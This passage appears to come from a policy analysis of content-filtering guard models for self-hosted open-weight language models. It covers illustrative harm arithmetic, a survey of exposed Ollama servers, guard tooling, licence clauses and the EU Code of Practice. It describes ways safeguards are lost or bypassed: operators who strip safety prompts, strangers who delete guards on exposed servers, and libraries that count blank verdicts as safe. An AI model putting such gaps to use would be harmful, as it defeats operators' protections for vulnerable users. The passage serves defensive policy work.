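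The more of the harm malicious operators cause, the more it matters that they leave the guard out. Suppose there are 1,000 local deployments. Diligent operators usually install guard updates, careless ones often don't, and malicious ones never do. The table shows how many harmful answers each group's deployments produce in a month without the update, and how many the update prevents if it blocks 80% of them wherever it runs. All the figures are invented.

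| Operators | Deployments | Harmful answers per deployment | Total | Share running the update | Answers prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diligent | 500 | 1 | 500 | 90% | 360 |
| Careless | 450 | 2 | 900 | 30% | 216 |
| Malicious | 50 | 28 | 1,400 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | | 2,800 | | 576 |

The update prevents about 21% of the harmful answers, even though it runs on 585 of the 1,000 deployments and blocks four in five harmful answers there. Malicious operators run only 5% of the deployments but produce half the harmful answers.

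In general, let h be a group's share of all harm, u the share of that group running the update, and r the share of harmful answers that the update blocks where it runs. With subscripts for diligent, careless and malicious operators,

share of harm prevented = r × (h_d × u_d + h_c × u_c + h_m × u_m)

For malicious operators u is zero, so the last term disappears. If r and the other two values of u were all 1, the result would be h_d + h_c, or 1 − h_m. This is the upper limit however much the guard improves, and in this example it is 50%.

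The limit depends heavily on the assumptions. If each malicious deployment produced 5 harmful answers instead of 28, malicious operators would account for about 15% of the total and the limit would be 85%. If each still produced 28, but those answers did twice as much damage as the others because the people asking were more likely to act on them, malicious operators would account for two-thirds of the harm and the limit would fall to a third. Nobody has reliable figures, because nobody can observe how people use models on private machines.

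Some people whose requests the guard blocked may also get the same answers from another model. If half of them did, the update would prevent only 288 answers (about 10% of the total) instead of 576. Patients who ask something dangerous on impulse are less likely to try another model than fraudsters are, so how much the benefit shrinks would depend on who was using the deployments.

A safeguard in the model's weights could prevent some of the harm that the guard can't. If it stopped half of the malicious operators' harmful answers, it would prevent 700, more than the guard update prevents across all three groups. Stopping half would be a very good result for any current method, and filtering could achieve it only for some kinds of harm.

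For the other half of the harm, getting operators to install the update matters more than improving the guard. A guard that blocked every harmful answer wherever it ran would prevent 144 more harmful answers than the original update. Keeping the same guard but raising installation among careless operators from 30% to 90% would prevent 432 more than the original update.

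## Deployments left unguarded by neglect, and what defaults, licences and laws can change

Some operators run a model without a guard because they want harmful output, and others because they never got round to installing one. Their deployments look the same from outside, but only the operators who neglected to install a guard are likely to respond to outside help. A fraudster will delete any guard that comes with the software, but a clinic whose contractor followed a tutorial that left out guards would probably keep it. Other operators remove a guard because of false alarms, and they might accept a less strict one.

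### What the survey of exposed servers measured

A survey that SentinelLABS published in January 2026 with Censys, a company that scans the internet, gives the best view of self-hosted models in use. Over 293 days they found 175,108 servers running Ollama that anyone on the internet could reach. The scans recorded 36% of the servers only once, while about 23,000 (13%) appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for nearly 76% of all observations. A missing safeguard matters most on these persistent servers because attackers can rely on them.

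More than 48% of the servers advertised tool calling, which lets a model run code or use other software. SentinelLABS rates tool calling on a server without access controls as the most severe risk it found. For example, a stranger could ask such a model to list the configuration files in a company's documentation, and a content guard would probably pass the request because it sounds harmless.

At least 201 servers, about one in 870, had system prompts that removed safety instructions. The true number may be higher, because SentinelLABS could see only prompts that the servers revealed and recognised only standard wordings, but even 50 times as many would be less than 6% of the total. The other servers weren't necessarily neglected. Some may have been short experiments, and an operator who wants harmful output can download a modified model and leave the system prompt blank.

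The survey did not measure how many servers ran a guard, but SentinelLABS counted the models installed on each server, so a similar scan could look for Llama Guard. The result would still be hard to interpret, because an application may never send messages to an installed guard, or may call a guard on another machine. A scan of exposed servers also misses those on closed networks, such as a clinic's, whose operators may also be more careful about guards.

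Researchers disagree about whether Ollama servers are exposed by default. SentinelLABS says Ollama accepts only local requests until someone changes a setting. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025), which found 320,102 public services running on 15 kinds of software, describes Ollama's interface as public by default and without a password. The two accounts may refer to different ways of installing Ollama. If some installations are public by default, their operators exposed them by leaving the settings unchanged.

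Operators who leave a server exposed can also lose a guard they already have. Xu and colleagues note that Ollama's interface lets a caller download, create, copy and delete models as well as use them. If the clinic's guard runs on an exposed server, a stranger could delete it. An application that treats a missing verdict as "safe" would then keep running without any check.

### How many operators run a guard

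There seems to be no published figure for the share of self-hosted deployments that run a guard. Download counts are the nearest substitute, but they are weak evidence. Ollama listed 30,600 downloads for Llama Guard 3 in March 2025 and 352,300 for ShieldGemma in May 2026. The counts are 14 months apart, so they don't show that ShieldGemma is more popular. Automated systems may download the same guard each time they rebuild an application, and some people use a guard only to label training data, as da Cruz Filho and colleagues did with Llama Guard 3.

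LangChain, which makes tools for building AI agents, surveyed more than 1,300 professionals for its *State of Agent Engineering* as 2026 began. Nearly 89% had observability, meaning records of what their agents do, and 52% ran evaluations, which test whether the agents do it well. This is only indirect evidence about guards, since neither practice is a guard. The gap suggests that teams adopt tools that record behavior more readily than tools that require them to define good behavior. A guard requires such a definition and can also block a customer, so its use could be even lower, but that is a guess. The respondents build agents professionally, and many probably use hosted models, so they may differ considerably from a clinic or a hobbyist.

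Researchers could get closer to an answer by searching public code for applications that load an open-weight model and checking how many also call a guard. They would miss private code and would have to separate working products from demonstrations, but they would at least count guards that applications use.

### Guards in common serving software

Ollama treats a guard like any other model. The operator downloads it with a separate command, and the application has to send it each conversation and act on the verdict. In Ollama's example for Llama Guard 3, someone asks how to adopt a llama and the assistant suggests stealing one from the zoo. The guard returns "unsafe" and S2, the code for non-violent crimes, but Ollama doesn't withhold the answer.

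Other common programs don't seem to switch on a guard by default either. These include vLLM and llama.cpp, which run models, and Open WebUI, which provides a chat page for them. An operator who follows the basic instructions for any of these gets a working chatbot without a guard.

Several frameworks make a guard easier to add. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI, describes two of them. Guardrails AI checks a model's output against rules that the developer writes. NeMo Guardrails keeps a model away from unwanted topics and uses a small programming language to control conversations over several turns. Both help developers who have already decided to add safeguards, but a neglectful operator has not made that decision.

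Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail library makes it easier to swap one guard for another. According to its documentation, it converts a guard's output into a standard form with a field called "valid", which is true or false. The application reads that field instead of searching the guard's output for "unsafe" or "Yes". This could prevent the failure described earlier, in which the clinic changes guards and its application starts letting every message through. The library also keeps category codes it doesn't recognise, so a new category in a later release wouldn't be lost.

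The library marks a message as valid unless Llama Guard's output contains "unsafe", so a blank or garbled verdict counts as a pass. To block messages with unclear verdicts, an operator has to check the guard's raw text, which the library also returns. The library gives no score for Llama Guard, so the operator can't adjust a threshold.

The library also limits which guard the operator can switch to. It supports the 1B and 8B versions of Llama Guard 3, but its developers left out Llama Guard 4 because it needs image-processing software that the library doesn't include. An operator who adopted any-guardrail to simplify updates would have to work around the library to install Meta's latest guard.

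### A guard in the default installation

Better tools leave the decision to the operator. Four other measures would put some of it in someone else's hands.

| Measure | Whom it reaches | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Guard installed by default | Operators who keep the standard setup | Nobody, once the software is on the operator's machine |
| Filtering by a hosting company | That company's customers | The hosting company |
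| Licence clause | Operators whom the model's developer can identify | The developer, by ending the licence or suing |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers of the most advanced models | The EU's AI Office |

A default reaches neglectful operators most directly because it requires no knowledge of guards. Cloud companies already offer ready-made packages that could include a guard. Xu and colleagues list one-click setups from DigitalOcean and Amazon's AWS that combine Ollama with Open WebUI. Besides including the guard's files, such a package would have to send every message through the guard and keep other applications from reaching the base model directly.

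New defaults spread slowly because they affect only new installations. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 10% of deployments run a guard today, 80% of operators would keep one that came with the software, and new installations replace 5% of the old ones each month. After a year, 46% of deployments would be new (1 − 0.95¹²), and about 42% of the total would have a guard. Progress could be slower where it matters most. The operators of servers that SentinelLABS saw only once may reinstall often, but the persistent servers could run the old setup for years. The package would also need a way to update the guard, or thousands of operators would end up relying on an old one.

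Memory limits the choice of a default guard. SentinelLABS found an average of four models per server by late 2025, so many operators have room on disk for another. But 72% of the compressed formats it recorded use four bits per parameter, which suggests that memory for running models is tight. The 1B version of Llama Guard 3 would need less than 1 GB at four bits per parameter and would fit almost anywhere, but Majhi and colleagues found that it caught almost no jailbreaks.

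Someone also has to choose the default policy. Mozilla.ai reports that Llama Guard, run through its library, wrongly flagged 2.8% of the harmless requests in XSTest and 12.6% of those in OR-Bench, two collections of requests that sound dangerous. A crime novelist or a security researcher would often run into such errors and might turn the guard off permanently. Developers of open software could fairly object that a package maker in one country shouldn't decide what people elsewhere may ask their own computers. Making the default easy for operators to adjust partly answers this objection.

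If most packages included the same guard, attackers would need to get past only that one. SentinelLABS raises a similar concern about base models, because nearly half the servers it found used the same compressed format. Package makers could offer two or three guards and choose among them at random, but they would have to maintain and test each one.

### Filtering by hosting companies

A company that runs an open model for its customers can filter their messages on its own machines. It can also update the filter for every customer, as the provider of any hosted model can.

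A company that hosts an image model can make some filters compulsory and let customers adjust others. Black Forest Labs offers one version of its image model FLUX.1 Kontext as a hosted service and another as open weights. According to NVIDIA's page for the open version, developers who use the hosted service cannot adjust or remove the filters for child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, but they can adjust the filter for gore. The open version also comes with filters, but each operator has to run them.

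Not every company that hosts open models takes on this job for its customers. Databricks, a data and AI company, offers models from several developers, including Llama 3.3 70B. It tells customers in *Applicable model developer licenses and terms* that they must comply with each model's licence and use policy. A clinic that moved its chatbot to such a service should ask whether anyone filters the messages, since the clinic may be the only party with a duty to filter them.

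Companies that only rent out servers usually don't see the prompts, so they can't easily run a guard, but they can shut down a server or block outside connections to it. SentinelLABS traced 32% of the exposed servers, or about 56,000, to the largest cloud companies. These companies could scan for open Ollama servers and warn the customers running them, which would protect against strangers better than a guard they can bypass. Another 32% were on home and telecom networks, where SentinelLABS says nobody may have the power to intervene.

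When a host filters messages, the operator loses some of the reasons for choosing an open model. The host has to process messages that an operator such as a clinic may have wanted to keep private, and its filter may block medical or security work that the operator considers legitimate. An operator who objects can move the model to its own hardware, and more malicious customers will do the same as more hosts filter.

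### Meta's recommendation and Black Forest Labs' requirement

Meta's licences control how people may use its models, but Meta only recommends a guard. The *Llama 3.2 Community License* requires users to obey the law and follow Meta's acceptable-use policy. Meta tells developers that they "should also take advantage of" the advice in its *Developer Use Guide*, which covers safeguards inside the model and around it. In the model card for Llama 4, Meta says the model isn't designed to run by itself and recommends adding Llama Guard and other tools, according to ConductAtlas' *System-Level Protections Recommendation*, a record of Meta's published terms. Running Llama without a guard therefore doesn't appear to break Meta's terms, although using it for fraud does.

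One of Meta's licence terms may keep some operators in the European Union from updating their guard model. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* doesn't grant people who live in the EU, or companies based there, the right to use multimodal Llama 4 models. Llama Guard 4 reads images as well as text, and Meta releases it under the Llama 4 licence. If it counts as one of those models, a clinic in Germany has no licence to run it and would have to stay with Llama Guard 3 or switch to another family of guard models. The restriction doesn't apply to people who only use a product that contains such a model.

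Black Forest Labs goes further and makes safeguards a condition of use. Its model card, *FLUX.2-dev*, says that "Filters or manual review must be used" with the model. Under clause 2(e) of the *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1*, an operator has two choices:

- It can run and maintain filters to prevent unlawful or infringing content. These can be the filters that Black Forest Labs supplies or others.
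- It can review the model's output for such content before distributing it, even privately.

The licence ends automatically if the operator breaks its terms, and the operator must then stop using the model. The operator must also cover the company's losses from claims that arise because a required filter was missing.

Companies that pay to use FLUX in a product have the same choice between filtering and review, under the *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* (2026) or, in other countries, the *Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms*. The EU version also lets Black Forest Labs require reasonable filters that it provides or endorses. It could then make customers install an improved filter after a new attack, which is the closest any of these licences comes to a compulsory guard update. Customers must also report data such as how many images they generate, and delete a model if the company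 tells them to. However, Black Forest Labs accepts no duty to provide updates, and customers pay for any changes needed to keep their own filters working.

The clauses would only partly suit a chatbot. They cover unlawful and infringing content, but a clinic also wants to stop lawful answers that could hurt a patient, such as encouragement to skip meals. Staff also can't read every answer before a patient sees it, as a designer can check an image before publishing it, so a similar clause for text models would usually mean running a guard in practice.

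A neglectful operator can miss the filter even when the licence has a binding clause. The FLUX.2 repository includes filters for prompts and images, but the sample code on the model card loads the model and generates a picture without calling any filter. Someone who copies that code for a charity's newsletter may comply by checking each picture before sending it out, but an operator who connects it to a public website where nobody checks the pictures would be in breach without having removed a filter. Adding the filter to the sample code might help such operators more than stricter wording in the licence.

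Black Forest Labs says it may contact known users of the model at random to confirm that they filter or review its output. It also asks websites and businesses that misuse its models to take the material down. The company can check only users it can identify. People must share their contact details to download FLUX.2 from the company's page, but other accounts re-upload FLUX models, and the company may never learn who downloads those copies.

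Random checks would also have to be frequent to have much effect. The model card showed 320,657 downloads in a month. Suppose that only 1% of them led to lasting deployments, and that the company knew about all of them and checked 50 each month. Each operator would then have about a 17% chance of being checked within a year. That might persuade a business with a reputation to protect to comply, but not an anonymous operator.

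Other licence terms have proved hard to enforce. In *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) cite allegations that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes despite a ban in the licence. They conclude that who can obtain the weights matters more than what the licence forbids. A guard clause could still work for many neglectful operators, because they are ordinary organisations that follow licence terms once a lawyer or an auditor points them out.

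Such clauses also make open development harder. Özcan and colleagues explain that open-source licences traditionally deal with copying and redistribution and don't restrict particular uses. According to the European Open Source AI Index (2026), which rates the openness of AI models, FLUX.2's licence lacks approval from the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source. The licence's ban on commercial use would be enough to explain that, even without the filter clause. But the filter clause also covers modified versions, so a volunteer who adapts the model takes on legal risk that an Apache 2.0 licence wouldn't impose.

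### The EU Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives model developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the code's chapter on safety and security, with a statement from its drafters. The chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones, and the drafters assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 developers. It places no duties on the clinic, which runs a model but doesn't develop one.

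Developers that sign the Code must adopt safeguards that can withstand attacks such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning, "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy". The Code lists eight safeguards, including filtering training data, filtering a model's inputs and outputs, and offering tools that other people can use to reduce risk. An open guard fits the second and third of these, but they are only examples, so a developer can comply without releasing one.

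The wording may also mean that a guard alone isn't enough for an open model. When signatories judge whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin for people bypassing or disabling a safeguard. A developer of open weights would therefore find it hard to rely mainly on a guard that operators can choose not to run. Özcan and colleagues say the Code instead encourages developers of open models to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to those who build on the model.

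The Code requires signatories to monitor their models after release, which could help them notice new attacks, the first step in patching. Its examples include reporting channels, rewards for finding flaws, and watching code repositories and public forums for signs of how people use the model. A developer that did this would hear about some jailbreaks even without access to operators' logs. Signatories must also withdraw or recall a model where necessary, but they can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

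Most models on private machines probably fall outside the chapter. The AI Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common rule of thumb estimates training as six calculations per parameter for each token of text. A 14B model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need

6 × (14 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁴

calculations, about an eighth of the threshold. SentinelLABS found that models of 8B to 14B were the most common size on exposed servers. The threshold may still catch many more large models as training grows. The drafters cite estimates that it could cover hundreds within a few years and want the Commission to keep the duties focused on the frontier.

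The Code lets open-source developers meet some of its other duties with a notice. Most developers must prohibit copyright infringement in their use policies, but open-source developers need only warn users about it in the model's documentation, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. A similar notice could tell operators that a model needs a guard and where to get one. This would reach more neglectful operators than a duty on a dozen developers and would keep the licence open, but it would work only on people who read documentation.

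Meta declined to sign the Code. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the company said that taking part could harm AI innovation in Europe, a concern ALLAI's president publicly disputed. The Code is only one way to comply, so Meta must still meet the Act's requirements for any model the Act covers. The AI Office has to judge whether it does, and the Code's drafters want the office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. Even at that size, the unit would supervise model developers and would not check whether the clinic's guard was switched on.
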